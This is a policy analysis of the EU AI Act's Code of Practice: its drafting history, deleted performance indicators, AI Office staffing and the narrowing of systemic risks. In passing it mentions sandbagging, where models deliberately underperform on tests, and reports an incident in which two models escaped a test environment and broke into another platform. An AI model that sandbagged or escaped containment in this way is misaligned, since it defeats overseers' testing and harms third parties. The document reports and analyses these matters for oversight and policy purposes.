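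Company pressure is also hard to separate from the Commission's own politics. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". She may have been responding to the two companies, but the Commission was already committed to cutting regulation generally. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory blamed that commitment for "opening the door" to the lobbyists. The Trump administration was pressing for lighter rules at the same time.

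Much of the critics' evidence concerns pressure on the Commission and the member states, but the independent chairs wrote the text, and the critics' account does not establish how that pressure reached them. The AI Office's legal advice may have been the link. If its political leadership wanted a lighter Code, the office could have taken a narrow view of what the Act permits, and participants were told that public transparency was removed because it had "no legal basis". The office could also have been right about the law. Determining which explanation is correct would require comparing the minutes of the provider workshops, the written submissions and the versions that circulated between March and July, change by change.

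Even a proven link would not show that the public lost anything, since a company's objection can be correct. If timing is enough to hold Google and Microsoft responsible for the change on discrimination, it is also enough to credit The Future Society and its allies with the paragraph on publication, which appeared within a week of the protest against its absence. Benifei said that the Act's negotiators had also secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version.

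## The chairs' defence of the final safety and security chapter

The nine chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety and security chapter compared the final text with other frameworks rather than with the earlier drafts that critics used. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called the chapter the best of its kind and offered it as a possible starting point for global standards. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

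Both sides could be right, because a framework can be better than all others and still be weaker than its own second draft. In their statement, the chairs did not name the other frameworks, say what they had conceded, or identify the laws that had constrained them. They spent most of it telling the Commission what to do next. They explained their drafting choices mostly in the chapter's recitals and in the drafting plan that accompanied the third draft.

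### Why the chairs left so much open

In the drafting plan, published by the European Commission in March 2025, the chairs wrote that AI technology was changing rapidly and that the Code had to balance specific commitments against the flexibility to update. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the final text, gives an example of how a fixed list of safeguards can fail. Language models became able to learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which early models could not do. Nobody had predicted this, and it gave people new ways to misuse the models. A list written before that change would not have covered these misuses, and companies could have complied with it fully without addressing them.

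Fixed targets are also easy to game. The chairs aimed to prevent companies from circumventing the measures, partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A proxy is an easily measured substitute for what matters, such as hours of testing for the quality of the tests. A company can put in the hours and learn very little. This is probably the best reason for doing without KPIs, although the chairs did not make that connection in the plan. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, adds that the structure of the final text helps because each measure serves a broader commitment, so a company that satisfies a measure on paper while defeating its purpose has still broken the commitment.

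The chairs relied on a standard that changes as the field advances, rather than a fixed list. The glossary distinguishes "best practice", which is what companies with these models accept as the best way to handle a risk, from the "state of the art", which is the forefront of research, governance and technology. Companies therefore can't keep the standard low by all agreeing to do little. According to the first recital, appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with something less advanced.

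For example, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when tested. If a university group publishes a better technique, the standard rises without anyone amending the Code, and a company may have to update its Model Report if the old tests now look unreliable. Campos expects that once the AI Office notices a good new method, it could ask companies to adopt it within eight to twelve months. Before the Code, researchers had to persuade each company separately, which was very hard if the method cost anything.

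However, the moving standard is firmer for finding out about risks than for reducing them. Samwald and colleagues require state-of-the-art methods for testing models, modelling and estimating risks, and checking whether safeguards work. The safeguards themselves must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attempts to break them. The first recital narrows the difference by saying that appropriate measures will "often" require the state of the art, but a company can always argue that its own case is an exception.

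The ninth recital is meant to deal with evasive readings. It calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each provision in light of its purpose, citing the pace of AI development. For example, the chapter lists eight kinds of safety mitigation, from filtering training data to limiting access to vetted users. A company that read the list literally could justify picking the cheapest by pointing out that it is on the list, but a purposive reading would require the company to show that its choice makes its model's risks acceptable. The seventh recital adds the precautionary principle, under which companies should take current trends into account when identifying risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

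Under other recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and a method that is equally safe and more efficient should be recognised as an advance. These principles are reasonable, but companies that want to do less will quote them, and someone will have to decide whether the principles justify doing less in each case.

### What the law allowed, and for how many companies

The main legal constraint was presumably that the Code could not add to the duties in the Act. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, gives an important example in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Act covers models placed on the EU market, so the Code does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, even though such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

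This is a good answer to anyone who wanted the Code to regulate internal models, but a weaker one to the charge of dilution. The Act gives so little detail on how to assess and mitigate risks that it could support strict or lenient measures, and the chairs had been willing to publish stricter versions of several provisions. Some of those may have turned out to have no legal basis, while others may have been among the "trade-offs". The chairs did not say which provisions fell into each group, so outsiders cannot tell which cuts the law required and which the chairs chose to make.

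The defence also draws support from the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The chairs mentioned OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. With so few companies, nearly all of them rich, the AI Office can discuss with each one what the state of the art requires. Open-ended duties would work much less well for hundreds of firms, many of which could not afford a safety department and so would need a checklist.

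In an FAQ on the third draft, the chairs used the same assumption to reassure smaller developers that the duties would rarely apply to them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, objected in its comments on that draft, *EU AI Act*, that small teams increasingly build state-of-the-art systems, partly from components that others have released openly. The final text gives such teams some relief, for instance by letting small companies submit less detailed Model Reports.

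The provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed also reduces the work for large companies. Campos describes a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model at once. If it can show that the most capable model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it does nearly all the work on that model. This concentrates effort where the danger is greatest, as the chairs intended, but the AI Office has to notice when a company relies on a comparison that doesn't hold.

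### Praise from outside experts

Several specialists agreed with the chairs that the chapter was an advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called it a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". CSET considered it critical that companies must define their risk tiers in advance, because this stops them from loosening their risk tolerance just before a release. Papadatos was most impressed by the duties to work out how a harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. He thought companies had mostly just compared test results with a threshold. Campos was most surprised by the rules on internal responsibility, under which named executives answer for managing the risks and a separate body oversees them.

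Their praise carries some weight because all three know the field, but they are not fully independent. Papadatos had taken part in the consultation and thanked Campos for comments on the article. But SaferAI had signed the protest about public transparency six days before the final text came out, so its founder was not an uncritical admirer. CSET and Papadatos also overstated what companies gain by signing. Both wrote that the Code brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but only a harmonised standard can do that.

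More importantly, the experts, like the chairs, mostly compared the chapter with what companies were doing rather than with the drafts. When Campos did compare it with the drafts, the verdict was closer to the critics', finding that the provisions on safety culture ended up "much weaker than the initial text" and that the loss of the whistleblower commitment was one of the biggest failures.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, had been less optimistic even about company practice. In March 2025 it wrote that the third draft drew largely on what companies already did, so the Code would be a useful compliance tool for now but would not robustly raise standards. It hoped that regular updates would strengthen the Code over time.

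### Who decides what is good enough

The main objection to the chairs' approach is that the strength of flexible duties depends on the regulator that judges compliance. An official without technical training can check whether a company met a numerical target, but deciding whether a safeguard is "appropriate" takes someone who understands the technology about as well as the company does and is prepared to argue. If the AI Office has too few such people, it will end up accepting the company's judgement.

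The problem is greatest in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because each company sets its own limit. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Papadatos accepts that such limits are hard to define for AI while AI risk management is so immature. But without a common limit, the AI Office has to assess each company's own limit before it can assess whether the company has kept to it.

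A regulator also can't judge incidents it hasn't heard about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business press article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

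The chairs could make two replies. First, some of the chapter's requirements are fixed. Companies must send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and checking whether they met the deadline takes no expertise. Second, a company can't simply assert that its approach was appropriate, because it has to keep a record of why it chose a particular method and produce it on request. Numerical targets would need expert supervision too, since someone would have to notice when a company had met a target without achieving its purpose. These replies show that a flexible code can work under a capable regulator. They give little reason to think it would work under a weak one, because somebody at the AI Office still has to read the company's reasons and recognise a bad one.

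The Code's supporters mostly concede this. Papadatos wrote that its success would largely depend on the Commission's political will and resources, and doubted that fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Campos expects the Code to lead careful companies to develop better methods, but he expects the worst to do as little as they can get away with and the EU alone to struggle to stop them. If that is right, flexible duties will have the least effect on the companies with the worst practices.

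The chairs also partly agree. They described the Code as only one part of a wider system and wrote that the Commission had to take several further steps for that system to succeed. The steps they requested are a fair guide to where they thought the Code depended on others.

### What the chairs asked for and what the Commission has done

The chairs' most urgent request was for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, numbers they took from a group of AI experts. They also wanted better hiring, modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but sends recruiters to California, pays technical staff well above normal government rates and hires quickly. They warned that if the EU recruited in its usual way, the talent would go to places like London.

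The AI Office has grown slowly. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had attracted people from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, but the safety unit still had no head. In 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. When the power to impose fines took effect, the unit had, on either count, less than half the staff the chairs had asked for.

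The total of 140 includes staff with other work to do, since the European Commission's list of the office's units includes robotics, health and AI for societal good. The target of 200 is better compared with the two units for regulation and safety, which together employed 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected about 40 more posts in these units during 2027, which would bring them to about 110, a little over half of what the chairs wanted.

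Even if only 15 providers are covered, the safety unit's 40 people are fewer than three per company. The office's workload is also growing, because the 2026 amendments gave it oversight of some AI systems built on general-purpose models, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office did send its first formal requests for information three weeks after its new powers began. But in October 2026 the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

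The chairs got little of what they wanted on scope. They had suggested raising the computing threshold, exploring thresholds based on capabilities, and giving companies a quick way to contest their classification. A year later, the computing threshold had not been raised. They had also asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. This is the narrow reading of the Act that Benifei and the other negotiators had attacked in March, so the chairs' own view of the law, and not just company pressure, may explain part of the final text on this point.

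The chairs also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching where the technology was heading, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They asked for a foresight unit of people with a strong technical record. The Commission's list of units does not include one, although staff in the safety unit may do some of this work. This is a serious gap because the Code's standard is supposed to move with the state of the art, and the office can't hold companies to advances it hasn't noticed.

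Two of the chairs' other requests have had more success. The Commission has opened a separate, confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, as Gao reports, though the chairs had also wanted it to carry the same rights as national reporting channels. The chairs had also asked the AI Office to be more active internationally. Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance, and the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

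The chairs asked the Commission to present, with the final text, a mechanism for updating the Code. It would include reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. The final chapter lacks the third draft's appendix on updates and sets no timetable. On a two-year cycle, the first review would be due in July 2027. The chairs acknowledged in the third draft's preamble that signatories would still need to sign any update. A company could therefore refuse a stricter version. The duty to match the state of the art avoids this problem because it can become stricter without new signatures, provided that the AI Office has enough staff to enforce it.

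## Whether dropping the performance indicators removed substance

Between December 2024 and March 2025, the chairs deleted all 49 key performance indicators (KPIs) on systemic risk. Whether this diluted the Code depends on what the KPIs measured and what the chairs wrote in their place, although a target of 80% seems to bind a company more tightly than a word like "appropriate".

### What the 49 indicators measured

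The KPIs in the European Commission's second draft were a mixed lot. Twenty-five had a numerical target, and seven others set a number of days or an interval. The rest described something a company should have or do, such as appointing a chief risk officer. They fall roughly into five kinds:

| Kind | Number | What the KPIs looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 9 | Whether a document or safeguard covered every case, almost always with a target of 100% |
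| Quality of tests | 6 | The share of tests that met a scientific standard |
| Effort | 11 | Hours worked, tests repeated, sources consulted, tools shared |
| Access and publication | 9 | Terms and deadlines for outside testers and for publishing documents |
| Internal organisation | 14 | Risk officers, audits, self-assessments, whistleblower channels |

The simplest KPIs measured completeness. To meet them, a company would set a tier at which it considered each risk it had identified unacceptable, give every tier safeguards or state that none existed yet, and apply security controls to every copy of a model's unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

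The quality targets for the highest risk tier were that 80% of tests be state of the art and 50% have been reproduced. For lower tiers, the state-of-the-art target was 50%. Across all tests, the target was for 75% to have high validity, meaning that their results were correct in the test setting and also held outside it.

The effort KPIs were the most ambitious. Companies would devote 10% of all research hours to exploratory safety research, which looks for dangers nobody has specified in advance. That target was zero for small companies and for companies of any size that released only open-source models. Companies would also work on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do so that a test does not underestimate it. The target for elicitation was 75% of the engineering hours that went into the company's largest non-safety project for the highest tiers, and 33% for lower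 tiers.

Under the access KPIs, outside assessors would get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. They could publish their findings after giving the company 60 days' notice.

None of these numbers was a settled rule. The chairs had published the KPIs as "potential" and "preliminary" and strongly encouraged comments on them. In March they added that some people had read the KPIs on internal responsibility as compulsory, "which was not our intention". So even if the second draft had become final, a company that spent 8% of its research hours on exploratory work would not clearly have broken the Code, although it would have had to explain the figure. Still, the deletion removed both the proposed benchmarks and the prospect of firmer ones, since the chairs had led readers to expect more KPIs in the final version.

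### The case against targets, and the reply

In notes after individual measures in the European Commission's third draft, the chairs explained why they had deleted the key performance indicators (KPIs). Six of these notes describe KPIs as "vulnerable to specification gaming", which in AI research means meeting the letter of a target while missing its purpose.

For example, a provider could meet the state-of-the-art target by reporting fewer tests. Suppose its Model Report contains ten tests for its highest risk tier, and seven of them are state of the art. At 70%, the provider misses the 80% target. It could reach 80% by replacing one weak test with a better one (8 out of 10) or by adding five good ones (12 out of 15), but both cost money. If it instead left two of the weak tests out of the report, its share would rise to seven out of eight, or 87.5%, and it would pass with less evidence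 than it had when it failed. It could still run those two tests, because the KPI counted only tests used in the report. The missing tests might have been worth little, but an older test can still help to compare a model with its predecessors, and the AI Office would never see the result.

The 30-day access target is much harder to game than a measure based on tests that the provider chooses for its own report, because an outside assessor makes the requests that are counted. The assessor knows the date of each request and notices if nothing happens, so the provider can't improve its record by deleting requests. The provider could still give poor access on the 29th day or plead the "exceptional circumstances" that the KPI allowed.

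The chairs objected that 13 of the 49 KPIs, all on testing and gathering evidence, could be gamed. They rejected the two on elicitation because, they wrote, counting engineering hours would not be sufficient and did not suit the size and structure of many providers. They gave no specific reason for dropping most of the others, including all those on access.

The draft that dropped the key performance indicators (KPIs) added other numerical requirements. It introduced fixed deadlines for the first report on a serious incident and extended the time companies must keep the records from 12 months to 36. It also brought back "systemic risk indicators", which measure how close a model is to a risk tier. Companies would use their best efforts to express their risk estimates in these terms, at least for the four risks that every signatory had to assess. These indicators are closer to what the public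 cares about than the KPIs were, because they measure what the model can do, while the KPIs had mostly measured what companies did. However, each company chooses its own indicators.

The usual reply to the chairs is that vague duties are harder to enforce. A company that misses a target has to explain itself, but if it tests a model for a week and calls this adequate, the AI Office has to show why a week is too short. Common targets would also have let the office compare companies. The chairs also gave up some comparability by dropping the requirement to define risk tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They said the requirement contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways.

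The second draft also contains an answer to the gaming objection. Under one of its recitals, signatories would interpret KPIs as intended to ensure the most effective assessment of risk. A provider that dropped two tests just to reach 80% would have violated that principle. But the AI Office would have had to discover the missing tests and prove why the provider dropped them, which is harder than judging the tests themselves.

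The reply is much stronger for some KPIs than for others, because checking a number can take as much judgement as applying a standard. An official could verify the 30-day target by comparing two dates, but to verify the 80% figure, they would first have to decide which tests were state of the art. The second draft defined these as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best available, which an official can't look up.

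### What became of them

The table traces 15 KPIs into the third draft and the final text, with two pairs of closely related KPIs each sharing a row. A KPI counts as absorbed if the final text requires at least as much as the KPI did, and as softened if the final text requires only part of what the KPI did. It counts as lost if the final text drops the level or deadline the KPI set, even if a general duty on the subject remains.

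| KPI in the second draft | Third draft | Final text | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unacceptable tier for every identified risk (100%) | Tiers compulsory only for four selected risks | As in the third draft | Softened |
| Safeguards for every tier, or a statement that none exist (100%) | Safeguards for each tier | High-level description of safeguards for each tier | Absorbed |
| A forecast for every tier not yet reached (100%) | Forecasts for tiers that depend on capabilities | A forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Softened |
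| State-of-the-art tests for the highest tier (80%) | State-of-the-art tests, with reasons for each | Tests that are at least state of the art | Absorbed |
| Reproduced tests for the highest tier (50%) | Reproducible tests | Reproducible tests | Softened |
| Elicitation hours compared with the largest non-safety project (75%) | State-of-the-art elicitation, no comparison | As in the third draft | Lost |
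| Research hours on exploratory safety work (10%) | Exploratory work, no share of hours | Open-ended testing, no share of hours | Lost |
| Tests re-run every six months (100% for the highest tier, 50% for others) | New assessment when circumstances change | Six-monthly Model Report updates for the most capable models, with exceptions | Softened |
| Evidence that does not depend on access to the model (two forms on average) | Duty to gather it, no minimum | As in the third draft | Lost |
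| Guidance shared with 10 organisations, and 3 new tools with at least 5 | Duty to share, no numbers | A recital on the advantages of sharing | Lost |
| Checks every six months that the Framework is adequate and the company follows it | Yearly check of adequacy | Yearly check of both, or sooner if needed | Softened |
| Access for outside assessors within 30 days | Free access, no deadline | Access, no deadline | Lost |
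| Outside assessors free to publish after 60 days | After 30 days at most | After 30 business days at most | Absorbed |

Deleting the KPIs on completeness changed almost nothing by itself. The second draft's measure on risk tiers already covered "each systemic risk" that a company identified, so a target of 100% only repeated that requirement. The Code became weaker on this point because the chairs rewrote the measure in the third draft. They made tiers optional for risks outside the list of four, after respondents said that tiers might not suit those risks.

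The required forecasts shrank in the same way. Suppose a company has defined four tiers for cyberattacks and its best model has reached the first. The second draft would have required it to estimate when it expected to reach each of the other three. The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, requires only an estimate of when it will have a model beyond the first tier, though the company must now also set out the assumptions behind that estimate. This is a real reduction because governments would most like to hear early about the distant tiers, although those are also the tiers a company is least able to forecast.

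Some of the rewriting was sensible. The second draft set a target of comparing every risk with and without safeguards, while the third requires this only "as appropriate". The chairs explained that some safeguards are part of a model's basic training, so a company can't simply switch them off for a test. On security, they let companies prioritize riskier versions of a model, such as those from later in a training run, over early ones that can do very little.

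The tracing suggests that the Code became less complete because the measures changed, as the critics argue, and that the chairs are right that dropping the KPIs was not the cause. The number of deleted KPIs is therefore a poor guide to what was lost.

**Quality of tests.** The chairs have the better case here. On paper, the final text is stricter because it requires tests to be at least state of the art, while the 80% target allowed one test in five to fall short. In the third draft, all but small companies also had to document why each test was state of the art, how valid it was and whether others could reproduce it. These duties covered only the tests a company used, so it could still leave out a test that it found hard to defend. But with the 80% target gone, a company can no longer go from failing to passing by leaving out weak tests.

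The chairs also made the scientific standard firmer in the third draft, in March. The second draft had signatories aim to have key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major conference. The third required results reported to the AI Office to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal. This is a demanding standard that a company can't meet by choosing a convenient denominator.

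One change was a clear loss. The second draft counted tests that someone had *reproduced*, while the later versions require tests to be *reproducible*. A company can argue that a test is reproducible without anyone repeating it, for instance by giving the AI Office its code and a description of its methods. But repeating a test can reveal an error that documentation would not. The 50% target would have been expensive, though, and there may not have been enough qualified people to meet it.

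The chairs entirely dropped another quality KPI, that 25% of tests be "fully portable" so that other researchers could run them easily. They considered this covered by reproducibility and by the provisions on sharing tools. By July, however, the code only had signatories "recognise" the advantages of sharing, so one of the chairs' two reasons no longer held.

Neither side is entirely right about the indicators that measured effort, but the chairs were right that the numbers were poor measures. In a company with 500 researchers, 10% of research hours is the time of 50 people, and the easiest way to reach that figure is to relabel work that researchers already do. The chairs feared that the target for sharing tools would create "perverse incentives", and a company could have met it by splitting one testing tool into three. The strangest indicator would have had 50% of licensees, the businesses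 that build on a model under licence, report "actionable evidence" on the highest risk tiers, so a company whose licensees found nothing wrong would have failed it.

Besides the numbers, the chairs removed a commitment that tied the resources for safety testing to a company's commercial ambitions. Under the second draft's measure on elicitation, companies testing for the most severe risks committed to "roughly matching" the effort they spent on their leading non-safety projects. No later version includes this commitment. The third draft refers instead to "adequate" computing budgets and "appropriate" staffing. A company that spends ten times as much on its next product as on its last no longer has to spend more on testing for that reason.

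LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. That description is fair for elicitation, since a company has to bring out a model's abilities as well as the best known methods can, however many hours this takes. It is less accurate for exploratory research, because no one can define in advance the result of a search for unknown dangers. The amount of effort is therefore nearly all a regulator can check, and without a required figure, a company could do a token amount of research and call it appropriate to its size.

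It would have been better to have companies report their hours without setting a target. The AI Office could then have compared the figures, and companies would have had little to game. The chairs partly did this in March, when they required Model Reports to document the resources given to testing teams.

The drafters also reversed part of one cut. In the third draft, they had replaced the six-monthly re-runs of tests with a duty to reassess when something changed, so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work". In July they restored the six-month interval as a deadline for updating the Model Report for a company's most capable models. A company can skip the update if, for example, the model hasn't changed. This requirement is weaker than re-running every test for the highest tier, but it doesn't depend on the company noticing a change.

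Most of what the second draft said about risk officers and auditors survived, because the chairs moved it from the KPIs into the measures. The third draft describes a board committee that oversees risk, a senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, who isn't responsible for selling products, and an independent internal audit function. A company that had all of these, or followed one of several existing standards, would be presumed to comply. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that some of the copyright KPIs also moved into the measures.

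Providers complained that self-assessing both the adequacy of their Framework and their adherence to it would create too much paperwork. In March the chairs removed the adherence check, but they restored it in July. Companies now have to record any instance in which they did not follow their Framework, and draw up a plan if they might fail to follow it again. This is more useful than the KPI it replaced, which required only that the assessments "yield a positive result", even though the company's own staff could carry them out.

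Two losses remain. One KPI would have had an external auditor confirm that the Framework was adequate or that the company was following it, and the final text has no equivalent. The KPIs on whistleblowing, which included anonymous channels for raising concerns and a record of how quickly the company responded, disappeared with the detailed commitment they belonged to.

The critics' case is strongest on access and publication. The chairs improved some terms for outside assessors. The third draft gave them free use of the model for research and access to versions without certain safeguards, and it halved the time a company could make them wait before publishing. But the chairs dropped the 30-day limit for granting assessors access and the deadlines for publishing Frameworks and Model Reports.

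The chairs' general objections don't explain why they dropped the deadline for answering access requests. Such a deadline is hard to game, takes no expertise to check, and resembles the incident-reporting deadlines they were adding in the same draft. Their note on outside assessment covers the kind of access, trade secrets and paperwork, but not timing. They could have kept the deadline and allowed more time for sensitive versions of a model. Under the final text, a researcher who has waited three months for access has no deadline to cite, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

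## Which risks companies must assess

The risks a company must assess depend on the list of systemic risks, which the chairs shortened from six to four. The performance indicators concerned how thoroughly a company would assess each risk.

### From six risks to four

Under the European Commission's first draft, signatories would treat six things as systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The list was rough, and the chairs asked participants which other risks to add. They described discrimination in a single line, "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies".

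The European Commission's second draft, from December, listed five risks. It moved automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", so companies would still have had to assess it. It kept discrimination and described it more fully, including "widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decision systems" and bias that passes from one model into the many products built on it. The chairs narrowed manipulation, which in the November draft had included misinformation and loss of trust in the media, to concentrate on election interference and coordinated campaigns.

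In March 2025 the chairs took discrimination off the list. The four remaining risks are also the four in the final text, though the definitions differ:

| Risk | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | "offensive cyber capabilities that could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
| CBRN | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear attacks or accidents" | The same, almost word for word |
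| Harmful manipulation | "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" that causes significant harm on a large scale | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| Loss of control | "inability to oversee and control" autonomous models, with possible large-scale threats | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |

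The final text defines manipulation more broadly than the third draft, from March, in one important way. Under the third draft, manipulation had to make people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A campaign that changed what millions of people believed about an election might not have counted if it had no provable effect on their votes. The final text also covers changes in beliefs, and it mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. It no longer mentions large-scale fraud, which the third draft gave as an example.

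### Assessing a risk and considering one

A signatory that must assess a risk has to analyse it, test the model for it, set a limit, and hold the model back until the risk is within that limit. If the signatory only has to consider a risk, it must decide whether the risk belongs on its list, and the other duties apply only if it does.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, gives the fullest account of this difference's effects in its critique *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Because the third draft required risk tiers only for the four selected risks, companies did not have to set a red line for discrimination. CDT added that external assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified and would not have to check whether it had left any out.

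The status of discrimination and privacy changed as follows:

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Signatories treat it as a systemic risk | Signatories "may" identify it as one |
| Second draft | Signatories treat it as a systemic risk | Signatories commit to considering it |
| Third draft | Signatories select it if it is foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities | As for discrimination |
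| Final text | Signatories put it through a set procedure, and assess it fully if they find it systemic | As for discrimination |

Critics are right that discrimination lost its place on the list of risks companies must assess. Their complaint about privacy is weaker, because no draft put privacy on that list, and the final text is firmer about privacy than the first draft was. The same is true of child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, which the chairs mentioned in the first draft only in an open question.

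In the European Commission's third draft, the measure itself says that signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they can reasonably foresee, provided it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The critics' usual word for the draft's treatment of these risks, "optional", is therefore also not quite accurate. But the chairs headed the list of other risks "for potential consideration", and added a note below it about risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate", which a company could have quoted to justify doing less.

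### How companies identify further risks

The chairs removed this ambiguity in July. Under the final text in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories must assess the four specified risks and also follow a procedure for finding others:

1. The company lists risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. The list has to be based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, public mental health and concentration of power. It also takes into account research, past incidents and information from the AI Office.
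2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Three characteristics from the Act's definition are essential: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the EU market, and spread along the value chain. Six others only contribute, such as the speed of the harm, how hard it is to reverse, and whether the risk grows with the model's reach.
3. It decides, on the basis of that analysis, which of the risks are systemic.

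A risk that passes the third step gets nearly the same treatment as the four specified risks. The main difference is that the company may use other criteria if risk tiers don't suit the risk. The company must also describe the procedure in its Model Report, so the AI Office can check how the company reached its conclusions.

This is better than the third draft because a company has to draw up the list whether or not it already foresees a problem. The chairs also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. WITNESS, which had criticised the third draft, called some of the final Code's updates "an important answer" to civil society's calls for stronger standards.

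### A test case: bias in hiring

Suppose employers across the EU use products built on one advanced language model to rank job applicants, and the model regularly places people over 50 below equally qualified younger applicants.

The risk of discriminatory bias would easily pass the first step, because non-discrimination is one of the examples and complaints about similar models would be relevant information. In the second step, it would meet two of the three essential characteristics. Its impact could be significant because many employers rely on the model, and the same bias would reach every product built on it. Discriminatory bias and the number of business users are both on the list of sources of risk.

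The remaining characteristic, that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, is harder to establish. A model much weaker than the most advanced ones can also rank CVs, and can disadvantage older applicants just as badly. The provider could therefore conclude in good faith that the risk lacks this characteristic and so is not systemic. It would describe its procedure to the AI Office, but the safety and security chapter would not then require it to measure the bias, set a limit for it or reduce it.

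The second draft did not let providers avoid analysing the risk in this way. The case closely resembles the chairs' example of high-stakes automated decisions. If the discrimination was illegal and large-scale, the provider would have had to analyse the risk and define an unacceptable level of it.

The result changes if the model does something new. An advanced model might run a whole recruitment process by itself, interviewing thousands of candidates by video, inferring their age or health from their speech, and deciding whom to hire. If weaker models could not do this, the provider would struggle to deny that the risk was specific to advanced capabilities. The procedure can therefore identify new kinds of discrimination, but it may miss familiar kinds that occur on a much larger scale.

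CDT cites research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understand the dialect better. This is good evidence against the assumption that bias is unrelated to capability. But it might not be enough for bias to count as a systemic risk under the final text, where being specific to high-impact capabilities is an essential characteristic and growing with capability is only a contributing one.

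Under the rules on incidents, if a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the breach is a serious incident, the signatory must report it within 15 days. The provider of the hiring model could therefore have to report a harm even though it was never required to look for it.

### Does the Act require the narrower list?

Critics, including the lawmakers who protested in March, saw this as the clearest case of the code being watered down. The third draft dropped a named risk that the first two had required companies to assess, and the chairs did not restore it. A poor choice of metric could explain the deletion of the KPIs, but not this change.

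In the third draft, the chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said they had dropped some risks because other laws dealt with them better, though they still considered those risks serious.

The first reason follows the wording of the Act's definition. CDT, like the lawmakers, objected that capabilities should decide which models are covered, not which risks count. It relied on the same recital about bias and discrimination, but a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it.

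Experts who count discrimination as a systemic risk often use the term more loosely. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers, lists structural discrimination and loss of control among 13 categories, but it describes systemic risks as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies and does not address specificity. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards propose reforms that would broaden assessments of systemic risk and include collective harms. Their proposal concerns what the rules should cover, so it is compatible with the chairs' reading of what the rules cover now.

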